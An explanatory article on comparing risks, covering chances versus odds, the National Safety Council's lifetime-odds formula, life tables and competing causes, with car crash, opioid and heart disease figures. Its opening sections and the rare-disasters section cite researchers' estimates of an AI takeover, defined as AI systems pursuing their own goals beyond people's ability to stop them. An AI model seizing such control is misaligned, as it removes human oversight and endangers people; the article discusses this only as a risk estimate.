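# Comparing risks from AI and everyday technology with lifetime risks such as dying in a car crash

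## Chances, rates and benchmarks

A risk comparison sets one danger beside another, usually a more familiar one. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, told a lecture audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). That would put AI ahead of both heart disease and motor vehicle crashes. The National Safety Council, a US organisation that compiles injury statistics, puts an American's chance of dying from heart disease at about 1 in 6 and from a motor vehicle crash at 1 in 101.

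To judge such a claim, a listener needs to know what outcome and which people each figure covers, over what period or amount of exposure to the hazard, and what evidence supports it.

### Four facts behind a risk figure

The outcome comes first because it is the easiest to leave vague. *Know Your Chances*, a guide to health statistics (Woloshin, Schwartz and Welch, 2008), estimates that out of 1,000 Americans, 5 will get colon cancer over ten years and 2 will die of it. A warning that colon cancer will "strike" a certain number of people could refer to either cases or deaths.

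Counts of motor vehicle deaths depend on which deaths are included. For 2024, the National Safety Council counted 42,789 in the United States, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, counted 39,254 in its *Quick Facts 2024*. NHTSA includes a death only if it occurs within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The Council includes deaths within a year of a crash, and also counts crashes in driveways, in parking lots and on private roads. According to the National Safety Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates*, NHTSA's two restrictions leave out 1,700 to 2,900 deaths a year, which accounts for roughly half to four-fifths of the gap in 2024. The newest counts, for the first half of 2026, also differ. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 deaths, and the National Safety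 Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 18,460.

In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Christiano giving a chance of maybe 20 percent that within a year AI will have stopped his listeners from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage. This outcome is broader than the one in tables of car deaths, which don't cover enslavement or collateral damage.

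A risk figure also depends on whose risk it measures. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* states that its figures are averages over the whole US population, and that one person's risk depends on their activities, where they live and drive, and what work they do. About 1 in 1,000 women aged 50 will die of colon cancer in the next ten years, compared with about 10 in 1,000 women aged 75. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles at 0.57 in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico. A figure can also mislead by including people who could never suffer the outcome. About 13,000 American women get cervical cancer each year, and dividing that number by all Americans, men included, gives half the risk that women face. Christiano was speaking about the people in one hall in Toronto, while the Council's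 1 in 101 describes an American born in 2024 with a lifetime of road travel ahead.

The period a risk covers can change the number more than anything else. For the same population, Woloshin and colleagues give the chance of getting colon cancer as 5 in 10,000 over one year, 5 in 1,000 over ten years and 53 in 1,000 over a lifetime. The lifetime figure is more than ten times the ten-year one because the risk climbs steeply with age. The Council gives the chance of dying from an accidental opioid overdose as 1 in 6,657 for 2024 and 1 in 84 for a lifetime. Christiano tied his warning to the next three years, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026), a much shorter period than the lifetime car figure covers.

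These figures rest on different kinds of evidence. The Council works from death certificates. NHTSA's total of 36,640 deaths for 2025 is a projection. The agency feeds early reports from the states into a statistical model and expects to revise the result slightly. An AI takeover, meaning a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control events and people cannot stop them, has no past cases to count or project from, so any probability has to come from someone's reasoning. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

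### The terms

A *chance* is the number of people who experience an outcome divided by the number who could. If lions bite 10 out of 100 lion tamers in a year, a tamer's chance of being bitten is 10 percent a year. "Probability" means the same thing, and so does "risk" in most health statistics.

Many published chances take the form "1 in N", which is compact but hard to compare because a larger N means a smaller chance. Woloshin and colleagues recommend expressing every chance out of 1,000 instead, which makes the larger number the larger risk. On that scale, the lifetime chance of dying in a motor vehicle crash is 9.9 in 1,000 (1 in 101), and the chance of dying from an accidental opioid overdose is 11.9 in 1,000 (1 in 84).

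*Odds*, in the strict sense, are something else. The statisticians Bland and Altman (2000), in *The odds ratio*, define them as the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If p is the chance,

odds = p / (1 − p).

In Bland and Altman's example, a die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a six, but the odds are 1 to 5 because one face is a six and the other five are not.

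By this definition "1 in 101" is a chance, although the Council prints it under the heading "odds of dying". One person in every 101 dies in a crash and the other 100 die of something else, so the true odds are 1 to 100. For a risk this small the difference hardly matters, because the chance is 0.0099 and the odds are 0.0100. Edinburgh Cancer Informatics' *Odds, Odds Ratios and Logistic Regression* also notes that the gap widens as events become more common. Heart disease, at 1 in 6, has a chance of 0.17 and odds of 0.20. An even chance has odds of 1 to 1, or 1.0, so a reader who mistook those odds for a probability would think the event certain. The Council's figures are still known as "lifetime odds", and it is simplest to read the term as meaning a chance.

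A *death rate* is the number of deaths per unit of population and time. The Council's figure of 42,789 motor vehicle deaths in 2024 works out to 12.6 deaths per 100,000 people per year. Unlike a raw count, a rate allows a fair comparison between countries of different sizes or between years.

*Exposure* is the amount of contact with a hazard, in trips, miles, years or uses. US vehicles covered 3,294 billion miles in 2024, about 9,700 for each resident, and the Council's count works out at 1.30 deaths per 100 million miles. Multiplying that rate by 9,700 miles a person gives the 12.6 deaths per 100,000 people. The rate per mile is more useful to a person deciding whether to make a journey, while the rate per person is more useful to a health department concerned with the toll on the population.

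The choice of rate also affects how much safety appears to have improved. US crash deaths fell by 44 percent per person and 64 percent per mile between 1975 and 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). The difference implies that vehicle travel per resident grew by more than half, which offset part of the safety gain per mile.

A *benchmark risk* is a familiar risk that someone compares another risk with. Roth, Morgan and colleagues noted in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990) that people often judge unfamiliar technologies this way. An American's lifetime chance of drowning is 1 in 1,025, about a tenth of the chance of dying in a motor vehicle crash. If heart disease is the benchmark instead, a fatal crash is about a seventeenth as likely. The benchmark risk can also change over time. NHTSA estimates that US traffic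 deaths fell by 6.7 percent between 2024 and 2025, so a technology that stayed equally dangerous would have looked slightly worse compared with driving.

*Background risk* is a person's chance of dying from any cause other than the one under discussion. Using 2004 death records, Woloshin and colleagues estimated that a 50-year-old American woman who has never smoked has a 37 in 1,000 chance of dying within ten years. Colon cancer accounts for about 1 of those 37 deaths, so her background risk in a study of colon cancer is about 36 in 1,000. Background risk is far lower at 20 and far higher at 80, so the same added risk would be a very different share of the total at those ages.

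### What a comparison is for

The same pair of numbers can be compared for different purposes. Sometimes the purpose is only to show how large a risk is. Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988), in *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, part of a manual for managers of chemical plants, observe that most people know how long three feet is but have no sense of how large a lifetime risk of 0.047 is. It helps to add that 0.047 is close to an American's 1 in 22 lifetime chance of dying from what the Council calls preventable causes.

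People use other comparisons to decide which risks to worry about. According to the Council's table, falls kill 1 American in 89, while too few airline passengers died in 2024 to calculate a figure. Someone who reads this may decide to worry less about flying and more about falling.

A comparison can also be used to argue that people should accept or refuse a risk. In the manual's example, a plant manager tells a public meeting that the factory's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting was, and seems to be asking the audience to put up with the emissions. Christiano's comparison instead supported refusing a risk, in lectures that called for an ability to slow or stop AI development.

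Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, made much the same distinctions between giving perspective, setting priorities and deciding what is acceptable. They also ran a small experiment that bears on whether these distinctions are real. They recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement and had them act as jurors in a mock case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. Every juror learned that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million to a pupil's lifetime risk.

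Thirty jurors first saw only that number. They rated the risk at 3.53 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and 54 percent found the company guilty of exposing people to unreasonable risk. The researchers then showed the same jurors a table of the lifetime risks of smoking, diet drinks, chest X-rays, peanut butter and living in a brick house, nearly all of them far larger. The average rating dropped to 2.13, and 21 of the 30 jurors lowered theirs, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

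So the table helped these jurors considerably in understanding the size of the risk, but did little to settle what was acceptable. It may also have influenced verdicts, though. Among 27 other jurors who saw the table before they judged anything, only 30 percent found the company guilty. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the numbers, because those jurors had also read a reassuring statement from an expert witness and had not already committed themselves to a verdict.

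Comparing figures for different periods or amounts of exposure can mislead readers. Over a lifetime, opioids are deadlier than car crashes. But comparing the one-year chance of a fatal opioid overdose, 1 in 6,657, with the lifetime chance of a fatal car crash, 1 in 101, makes opioids look about 66 times less deadly. The error is harder to notice when one figure is for a single event, such as a flight, an asteroid impact or a technological transition, and the other is for a whole lifetime.

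A count and a judgment can look alike when written as percentages, but treating them as the same sort of number mixes two kinds of evidence. The Council can trace its crash figure to death certificates for 42,789 people. Christiano relied on his own reasoning when he put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI development goes as fast as it can.

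## How the National Safety Council calculates lifetime odds

The 1 in 101 figure for motor vehicle crashes comes from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit founded in 1913 and chartered by Congress. Its stated mission is to eliminate preventable deaths at work, at home and on the road. The council published *Injury Facts*, its yearbook of accident statistics, in hardcover for 98 years before starting to move it online (National Safety Council, 2018).

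The National Safety Council drew up its list of odds because people, especially reporters, kept asking for it. Its *What are the odds of dying?*, in an edition based on 2001 deaths, gives two typical questions, one about lightning and one about plane crashes.

The list is also meant to correct misplaced fear. In the National Safety Council's *Knowledge is power* (2015), the Council's president, Deborah Hersman, said that "Americans worry about the wrong things" and that motor vehicle crashes killed 865 times as many people as commercial plane crashes. The release paired everyday dangers with frightening ones, such as a fall (1 in 144) with a cataclysmic storm (1 in 6,780). KQED's *Opioid Overdoses Surpass Vehicle Crashes on Leading Causes of Death List* quotes Ken Kolosh, the Council's manager of statistics, as saying in 2019 that "we're terrible at assessing our own risk." The Council chooses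 its pairs to draw attention to accidents that people can prevent, though this does not make the numbers wrong.

### From death certificates to a table

Each row of the list is based on death certificates. Registration offices in 57 jurisdictions send their records to the National Center for Health Statistics, a federal agency. Each death has a cause code from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. For example, W54 is a dog bite, X33 is lightning, and V01 to V99 are transport accidents. The Council adds up the deaths under the codes for each row. It cites the Census Bureau as the source of its population and life expectancy figures.

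Any mistake on the death certificates also affects the odds. KQED mentions a study in the journal *Addiction* that found official records may have undercounted opioid overdoses by as much as 35 percent.

The lifetime odds also depend on which cause-of-death codes are included. The opioid row covers only accidental deaths, and the National Safety Council's *Age and Cause* counts 51,088 of them in 2024. Another 2,957 people died of overdoses that were intentional or of undetermined intent. Including them would raise the lifetime odds from 1 in 84 to 1 in 80.

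Some rows also overlap, so adding them up counts some deaths more than once. A suicide by gun, for example, appears in the rows for suicide, guns, and suicide with a gun.

### The formula

The Council's calculation has two steps:

one-year odds = population / deaths in that year

lifetime odds = one-year odds / life expectancy at birth

For 2024, the National Safety Council uses a population of 340,110,989 and a life expectancy of 79.0 years. Dividing the population by 51,088 accidental opioid deaths gives one-year odds of 1 in 6,657. Dividing 6,657 by life expectancy gives lifetime odds of 1 in 84.

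The second step adds up the chances from each year of life. A 1 in 6,657 chance of a fatal overdose every year for 79 years adds up to about 1 in 84. The Council describes both the one-year and lifetime odds as approximations. A life table, which applies a separate death rate at each age, gives a more exact answer.

The National Safety Council uses the same population and life expectancy for every cause of death. Dividing the population (340,110,989) by life expectancy (79.0 years) gives about 4.3 million, so the 2024 lifetime odds of dying from a given cause are 1 in (4.3 million / deaths from that cause). If the odds are 1 in N, dividing 4.3 million by N gives roughly the number of deaths. The table below does this for a selection of causes from the Council's current list.

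| Cause | Lifetime odds, 2024 | Deaths in 2024 implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1 in 6 | 660,000 to 780,000 |
| All preventable causes | 1 in 22 | 196,000 |
| Opioid overdose (accidental) | 1 in 84 | 51,300 |
| Suicide | 1 in 88 | 48,900 |
| Fall | 1 in 89 | 48,400 |
| Guns (all intents) | 1 in 97 | 44,400 |
| Motor vehicle crash | 1 in 101 | 42,600 |
| Pedestrian incident | 1 in 492 | 8,750 |
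| Drowning | 1 in 1,025 | 4,200 |
| Choking on food | 1 in 2,367 | 1,820 |
| Cataclysmic storm | 1 in 14,115 | 305 |
| Dog attack | 1 in 33,899 | 127 |
| Hornet, wasp and bee stings | 1 in 42,626 | 101 |
| Lightning | too few deaths | fewer than 20 |
| Passenger on an airplane | too few deaths | fewer than 20 |

The Council rounds lifetime odds to whole numbers, so its figure of 1 in 6 for heart disease covers anything from 1 in 5.5 to 1 in 6.5. Annual deaths from heart disease could change by 100,000 without changing the printed figure.

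Converting deaths to lifetime odds doesn't change how two rows of the same list compare, because both rows use the same population and the same 79 years. Comparing 1 in 84 with 1 in 101 gives the same ratio, apart from rounding, as comparing 51,088 deaths with 42,789. The lifetime form matters only when a row is compared with a figure from elsewhere, such as a probability of an AI catastrophe based on judgment.

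Longer life expectancy slightly raises the calculated lifetime risk. CDC's release *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026) reports a rise from 78.4 years in 2023 to 79 in 2024. Under the formula, this increases the lifetime chance of dying from each cause on the list by a little under 1 percent, even if the death rates stay the same, because people who live longer are exposed to the risks for more years.

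### Working back from 1 in 101

For motor vehicles, multiplying 101 by 79.0 gives one-year odds of 1 in 7,979, and dividing the population by 7,979 gives about 42,600 deaths. The Council's count is 42,789, and rounding accounts for the difference.

IIHS reports only 39,254 deaths for the same year, based on the federal crash census. With that count, the same formula gives lifetime odds of 1 in 110.

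Much of the gap comes from the narrower federal definition of a crash death. The National Safety Council estimates that the 30-day limit excludes 800 to 1,000 deaths a year and that the public-road limit excludes another 900 to 1,900. Adding both groups to the federal count gives lifetime odds of between 1 in 102 and 1 in 105.

The Council's count suits someone asking how likely a car is to kill them, since a death in a driveway or after two months in hospital surely belongs in that total. The federal count is better for comparing human drivers with driverless cars on public streets, provided the driverless figures follow the same rules. The two counts differ by about 9 percent, which is small beside most of the differences in the list but large enough to matter when two risks are close. Guns, at 1 in 97, rank just above motor vehicle crashes on both counts, by 4 percent on the Council's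 and 13 percent on the federal one.

### How the figures move

The National Safety Council calculates the lifetime odds in each edition of its list from a single year of deaths, assuming that year's death rates will stay the same for a lifetime. The odds therefore change with the year used.

| Year of deaths | Motor vehicle crash | Accidental opioid overdose | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1 in 112 | not comparable | 1 in 144 |
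| 2016 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 109 | 1 in 119 |
| 2017 | 1 in 103 | 1 in 96 | 1 in 114 |
| 2019 | 1 in 107 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 106 |
| 2022 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 | – |
| 2024 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 84 | 1 in 89 |

The 2011 row comes from the Council's 2015 list. That list's overdose entry, 1 in 234, covered only prescription painkillers. The 2017 row comes from the Council's *For the First Time, We're More Likely to Die From Accidental Opioid Overdose*. Infoplease's *Top Ten* (2021) reprints the figures for 2019, and Statista reprints those for 2022.

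The lifetime chance of dying in a crash has stayed within a fairly narrow range. It rose by a fifth between the best year in the table, at 1 in 112, and the worst, at 1 in 93. Much of that rise came between 2019 and 2021, when the National Safety Council recorded a 20 percent increase in deaths. Deaths then fell for three years.

The figures for opioids changed much more. CDC's *Mortality in the United States, 2022* gives a life expectancy of 77.5 years. With that year's population of 333 million, lifetime odds of 1 in 55 imply about 78,000 deaths. In 2024 the Council counted 51,088. Most of the fall came that year, when deaths dropped by 34 percent among men and 29 percent among women, according to the Council's *Drug Overdoses*.

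"Lifetime odds" apply the present death rate to a lifespan of 79 years. On the list, the odds of dying from an accidental overdose are 1 in 55 for a baby born in 2022 and 1 in 84 for a baby born in 2024. There is no good reason to believe that the risks of two children born two years apart differ so much. Both will reach the most dangerous ages around the middle of the century, and neither figure includes a forecast of the drug supply at that time.

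The lifetime odds of dying from a fall have risen steadily by this measure, and in 2019 they slightly exceeded the odds of dying in a car crash. Kolosh attributed the increase between 2016 and 2017 to more recorded falls among older adults as the population ages. A country with more old people will have more fatal falls even if an 80-year-old is no more likely to fall than before, and the Council's formula does not separate the effect of an aging population from a change in risk at a given age.

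### Causes with fewer than 20 deaths

The current list has no odds for lightning, railway passengers or airplane passengers. The Council leaves out any figure based on fewer than 20 deaths, because such figures are likely to vary widely from year to year.

Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, treat a year's death count as one of many results that the same circumstances could have produced. If deaths occur independently and at a low rate, a count of D deaths has a standard error of √D, or 1/√D as a share of the count. That share is about half a percent for 42,789 crash deaths and 22 percent for 20 deaths. With 20 deaths, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 deaths to 31, which corresponds to lifetime odds from 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 140,000.

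Federal statisticians long used the same cutoff for death rates. Kochanek and colleagues call it convenient, "if somewhat arbitrary". Starting with 2023 deaths, the statisticians replaced it with a minimum of 10 deaths and a separate test of the confidence interval's width, but the Council still uses 20.

The Council's older lists had no such rule. The 2001 edition gave lifetime odds of 1 in 1,230,975 for streetcar occupants, based on three deaths, and 1 in 3,692,925 for a leftover category of transport accident, based on one. As late as the 2017 data, the Council gave odds of 1 in 243,765 for train passengers, which corresponds to 17 deaths. Three deaths are too few to support seven-digit precision, so the rule is an improvement. However, it also excludes any risk smaller than 1 in 215,000, which is what 20 deaths correspond to when the constant is 4.3 million.

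Air travel is near that floor, and its published odds have varied. The Council put the lifetime odds of dying in a commercial plane crash at 1 in 96,566 in its 2015 list, which implies only about 40 deaths. It gave 1 in 205,552 for "a plane crash" for 2016 and 1 in 188,364 for an airplane passenger for 2017. It gave no figure for 2024. Because the labels changed, it is hard to say how much of the variation is a trend.

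Which accidents a row covers can matter more than the trend over time. In the 2001 edition, the row for all air and space accidents had 918 deaths and odds of 1 in 4,023. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* counts 321 civil aviation deaths in 2024, none involving a scheduled airline and nearly all in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. That total would give lifetime odds of about 1 in 13,400, slightly higher than the odds of dying in a cataclysmic storm. The missing figure is therefore reassuring for people who never fly in small planes, but not for weekend pilots.

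*Airplane Crashes* describes the passenger's lifetime odds as "too small to calculate". The main table's wording, "too few deaths in 2024", is better, because the missing figure reflects one year's deaths rather than the long-term risk. If a single airliner crash had killed 100 people in 2024, the table would have listed odds of about 1 in 43,000, even though the long-term risk of flying would have been no higher. The √D calculation understates this kind of variation because it assumes that deaths are independent, which is not true of passengers on the same plane.

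Storms also kill in clusters, and they show the swings clearly because they usually stay above the cutoff. The Council's lifetime odds of dying in a cataclysmic storm were 1 in 68,388 based on deaths in 2001, 1 in 6,780 for 2011, 1 in 31,394 for 2017 and 1 in 14,115 for 2024. A newborn's actual lifetime risk does not rise tenfold and then fall roughly fivefold within those years, so an average over several decades would be a much better guide than any one of them.

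The method cannot estimate the risk of even rarer disasters. The 2001 edition gave odds of 1 in 217,231 for "operations of war", based on 17 deaths, and a dash for radiation, which had no deaths. These entries accurately record deaths in 2001, but they are of very little use for estimating the risk of a nuclear war or a reactor accident. A danger that kills nobody in most years and a great many people in one would get a dash in almost every edition. An AI takeover would also get a dash, which would not be evidence that the risk is small.

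### Averages addressed to "you"

The National Safety Council warns that its odds are population averages. Its main data page states that they "do not necessarily reflect" a particular person's chances, while an older page states more bluntly that they "do not reflect" them.

The lifetime odds are averages across the population, but the Council's own headlines present them as personal odds. The current list appears under a sentence that begins "Your odds of dying", and the title of the 2019 announcement about opioids included "We're More Likely to Die". Journalists also addressed the reader directly, as in Cook's (2019) *You are now more likely to die of an opioid overdose* and Chodosh's *You're now more likely to die from opioids than in a car crash*, although Chodosh's text uses the phrase "the average American".

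Writers sometimes also report lifetime odds as annual ones. After a plane crash in Washington, Ben Sherwood, the publisher of the Daily Beast, wrote that the annual risk of dying from a dog attack was 1 in 54,000. At that rate, dogs would kill about 6,300 Americans a year. The Council's 2024 odds imply 127, so Sherwood's figure is almost certainly a lifetime risk mislabeled as annual.

Chriss criticized the opioid headlines in *National Safety Council's Misleading Report on Opioids*, arguing that a risk should be measured among the people exposed to it. Nearly everyone rides in cars, but the typical American "does not have any opioids to overdose on". *Reason*'s response, *Are You More Likely to Be Killed by Opioids Than a Car Crash?*, added that the average combines very different kinds of drug use. By its rough calculation, 17.5 of every 1,000 heroin users died from drug-related causes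 in 2017. That is about 1 in 57 in a single year, higher than the Council's lifetime odds of 1 in 96 for the average American. For patients taking prescribed opioids, *Reason* cites a North Carolina study that put the risk at about 0.022 percent a year, roughly an eightieth of the heroin users' risk.

Both critics are right about the headlines. The average does not account for whether a particular person uses opioids, so an adult who has never used one should not think an overdose is more likely than a crash. But Chriss goes too far in calling the general comparison statistically meaningless. More Americans did die of accidental overdoses than in crashes, which matters when deciding where to spend public money. A population average is also a reasonable starting point for the person the Council describes, a newborn whose habits nobody can yet know.

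*Reason* also argues that the average works better for cars, since anyone who rides in one runs some risk. That is true, but crash risk also varies a good deal between groups. IIHS reports 16.9 crash deaths per 100,000 men and boys in 2024, against 6.3 per 100,000 women and girls. With a life expectancy of 79 years for both sexes, the Council's formula gives lifetime odds of about 1 in 75 for males and 1 in 202 for females, compared with a federal average of 1 in 110. Men make up almost exactly the same share of crash deaths and opioid deaths, a little over 70 percent. The two causes differ more by age. People aged 25 to 54 are 39 percent of the population and 46 percent of those who die in crashes, but 70 percent of those who die of accidental opioid overdoses.

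## Lifetime risk measured with a life table

A life table accounts for how death rates vary with age and how many people survive to each age, which the Council's formula does not. The two methods give nearly the same lifetime risk for car crashes, but their results for heart disease differ by more than 40 percent.

### Following 100,000 newborns

A life table follows an imaginary group of newborns through the current death rates at each age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the American death rates of 2024 to 100,000 newborns. Of these, 553 die in the first year, 98,950 reach age 20, 84,133 reach 65 and 43,776 reach 85. The 100,000 live a total of 7,897,103 years, an average of 79.0 each, which is the life expectancy in the Council's formula.

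To get the lifetime risk of one cause, multiply the death rate from that cause at each age by the number of years the group lives at that age, add up the results, and divide by the number born:

lifetime risk = Σ (mₓ × Lₓ) / l₀

Here mₓ is the death rate from the cause at age x, Lₓ is the total number of years the group lives between ages x and x + 1, and l₀ is the number of births, 100,000. The calculation uses years lived instead of the number of people because someone who dies partway through a year is at risk for only part of it.

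The table below does this for car crashes, using deaths and populations by age from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Older people* (2026).

| Age | Crash deaths per 100,000 people per year | Years lived by 100,000 newborns | Expected crash deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 1.93 | 1,589,050 | 31 |
| 16–29 | 15.59 | 1,381,518 | 215 |
| 30–49 | 13.58 | 1,925,030 | 261 |
| 50–69 | 12.42 | 1,753,549 | 218 |
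| 70–84 | 12.95 | 954,135 | 124 |
| 85 and over | 17.31 | 293,821 | 51 |
| All ages | – | 7,897,103 | 900 |

About 900 of the 100,000 newborns, or 1 in 111, die in a crash. Splitting the same data into the 16 age groups that IIHS publishes gives 902 deaths and the same odds.

These are federal crash counts, for which the Council's formula gave 1 in 110. The Council's own count is higher, and older people account for a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. The National Safety Council's *Older Drivers* gives 9,727 deaths at age 65 and over in 2024, while the IIHS age groups add up to 8,019. That difference is nearly half of the total gap between the two counts, perhaps because frail people more often die of their injuries after the 30-day limit for federal counts. Scaling the life-table calculation up to the Council's count, separately for people under and over 65, gives about 1 in 101,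 the figure the Council publishes.

### Competing causes

Some of the 100,000 newborns die of a heart attack at 70 but would otherwise have died in a crash at 80. Heart disease is a competing cause of death, meaning one that may kill a person before the cause being studied can. The meaning of "lifetime risk" depends on whether and how a calculation counts competing causes.

Wilmoth (2009), in *The lifetime risk of maternal mortality*, worked through three meanings for deaths from pregnancy and childbirth. With sums running over ages 15 to 49, they are:

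- other causes ignored: Σ mₓ
- other causes counted, starting from birth: Σ (mₓ × Lₓ) / l₀
- other causes counted, starting from age 15: Σ (mₓ × Lₓ) / l₁₅

Ignoring other causes of death means assuming that every newborn girl lives through all 35 of those years. It also means counting women as still at risk after they have died in childbirth, although the yearly rates are too low for this to matter. Lifetime risk counted from birth allows for deaths from other causes, including those in childhood. Counting from 15 leaves out childhood deaths because it covers only girls who have reached an age at which they could become pregnant.

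Wilmoth's worked example uses a survey in Bangladesh covering 1998 to 2001. At ages 20 to 24, the maternal death rate was 0.439 per 1,000 women a year. A woman certain to survive those five years would face a risk of 5 × 0.439, or about 2.2 in 1,000. But the life table gives only 4.518 years lived in that age band per girl born, because some girls have already died, so the risk is about 2.0 in 1,000. Adding the results for all age bands gives the lifetime figures below. The figures for sub-Saharan Africa assume the same maternal death rate at every age from 15 to 49, because data by age are not available for most countries.

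| Meaning of lifetime risk | Bangladesh, 1998–2001 | Sub-Saharan Africa, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes ignored | 1.25% | 5.42% (1 in 18) |
| Other causes counted from birth | 1.11% | 3.56% (1 in 28) |
| Other causes counted from age 15 | 1.22% | 4.47% (1 in 22) |

The choice of starting age matters more in sub-Saharan Africa because about one girl in five there died before turning 15. Counting from birth includes these girls, which lowers the lifetime risk of dying in childbirth even though childbirth is no safer.

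Across the methods Wilmoth compared, the lifetime risk of maternal death in sub-Saharan Africa ranged from 1 in 29 to 1 in 17. Most of that range comes from the three meanings of lifetime risk. The 1 in 17 comes from the method used for the United Nations estimates for 2000, which ignored other causes of death and then added a fifth to allow for pregnancies that do not end in a live birth. Wilmoth considers this addition a mistake because the underlying ratio measured deaths per live birth, not per pregnancy. The 1 in 29 counts from birth and assumes that childbirth is equally dangerous at every age, an assumption that made the Bangladesh figures about a sixth too low.

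The UN adopted Wilmoth's preferred measure, which counts from age 15, for its 2005 estimates. The old method gave results about 20 percent higher on average, so anyone comparing the 2000 and 2005 estimates could have mistaken the change in method for a real fall in risk.

In the United States, 99.2 percent of newborns reach age 15, and starting the count at that age changes the lifetime risk little. Ignoring other causes of death raises the estimate more, mostly at older ages. At 2024 crash rates, the risk of dying in a crash up to age 85 is 1 in 103 if other causes are ignored, and 1 in 118 if they are included using a life table.

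### Testing the Council's formula

Everyone dies eventually, so the lifetime risk of dying from any cause should be 100 percent. A life table gives this result because all 100,000 newborns in it eventually die. The Council's formula gives only 71 percent. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,072,666 deaths in 2024, or 0.903 percent of the population, and the formula multiplies that percentage by a life expectancy of 79.0 years.

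The formula would be exact in a population whose size and age structure never changed. Imagine a country where B babies are born every year, death rates stay the same forever, and nobody moves in or out. If life expectancy is e₀, the country has B × e₀ inhabitants. Let R be the true lifetime risk of some cause. Each year's babies will eventually account for B × R deaths from it, and since every year is alike, B × R people also die of it in any single year. The Council's formula then gives the right answer:

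(B × R) / (B × e₀) × e₀ = R

For all causes together, R is 1, so the yearly death rate in such a country must be 1/e₀. With a life expectancy of 79.0 years, that is about 1,266 deaths per 100,000 people. The actual American rate is 903, or 71 percent of that.

The formula in effect divides each cause's deaths by 4.3 million, the number of people who would die each year in an unchanging country with America's population and life expectancy. The actual number of deaths is lower, at 3.07 million, because the United States has fewer very old people than such a country would. People aged 85 and over make up 1.9 percent of the actual population, compared with 3.7 percent of the life table's, because they were born before 1940, when the country was much smaller. Nearly 14 percent of people in this age group die each year, so having fewer of them greatly reduces the number of deaths.

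The formula therefore understates the risk from causes that kill mainly old people. Heart disease killed 683,491 Americans in 2024, for which the formula gives lifetime odds of 1 in 6.3, but it accounted for 22.2 percent of all deaths that year, or 1 in 4.5. A life-table calculation, using the deaths by age in CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024*, gives about 22.8 percent, or 1 in 4.4. For Alzheimer's disease, which kills almost nobody under 65, the formula gives 1 in 37 and the life table about 1 in 24. The Council's 1 in 89 for falls probably understates the risk for the same reason.

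This problem has little effect on crash figures because the death rate from crashes is fairly flat across adult life. If a rate were identical at every age, the age structure of the population would make no difference, and the formula would be exact in any country. The Council's figure for cars is therefore about right, but its figure for heart disease is too low, which distorts the comparison. Heart disease is about 16 times as likely as a crash to kill an American according to the Council's numbers, and about 23 times as likely according to the life table.

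Ashwini Sehgal, a professor of medicine at Case Western Reserve University, published life-table estimates based on deaths in 2018. According to MinnPost's *One in 66 Americans will die from a drug overdose* (2020), Sehgal put the lifetime risk of dying in a crash at 1 in 109, or 0.92 percent. The Council's formula gives 1 in 106 for the same 39,404 deaths, using a population of about 328 million and a life expectancy of 78.7 years.

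The small difference is partly due to the ages at which the calculations stop. Sehgal added up risks only to age 85, according to Case Western Reserve University's *New study calculates lifetime risk of death from firearms and drug overdoses* (2020). In the 2024 crash calculation, deaths after 85 make up about 6 percent of the total. Adding a similar share to Sehgal's figure would raise it to about 1 in 103, a slightly higher risk than the Council's formula gives.

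For overdoses, the error is in the opposite direction. The formula gives a lifetime risk of 1 in 62, which is higher than Sehgal's 1 in 66 for the same 67,367 deaths. Overdoses mostly kill people of working age, who make up a larger share of the actual population than of the life table's population.

### Today's death rates for 80 years

Like the Council's formula, even a perfect life-table calculation is not a forecast. Arias and colleagues distinguish two kinds of table. A cohort table records what happened to real people born in a given year, and nobody can complete one until all of those people have died. A period table, which Arias and colleagues call a "snapshot", applies a single year's death rates to a whole imaginary lifetime. All the figures above come from period tables.

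Death rates can change considerably within a lifetime. *Age-Adjusted Death Rates for Four Selected Mechanisms of Injury* (2021) compares American rates over 40 years, adjusted for changes in the population's age mix. Between 1979 and 2019, traffic deaths fell from 22.1 to 11.1 per 100,000 people a year, while drug poisoning deaths rose from 3.0 to 21.6. A life table made in 1979 would have shown the lifetime risk of dying in traffic as roughly seven times that of dying from drug poisoning, but by the time a child born that year turned 40, drug poisoning was causing nearly twice as many deaths as traffic.

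Rates can also move in different directions at different ages. The National Safety Council's *Deaths by Age Group* reports that over the last ten years crash death rates fell in every age group under 25 and rose in every older group. If this continued, today's children would face a lower risk than the current table implies until about age 25 and a higher risk after that.

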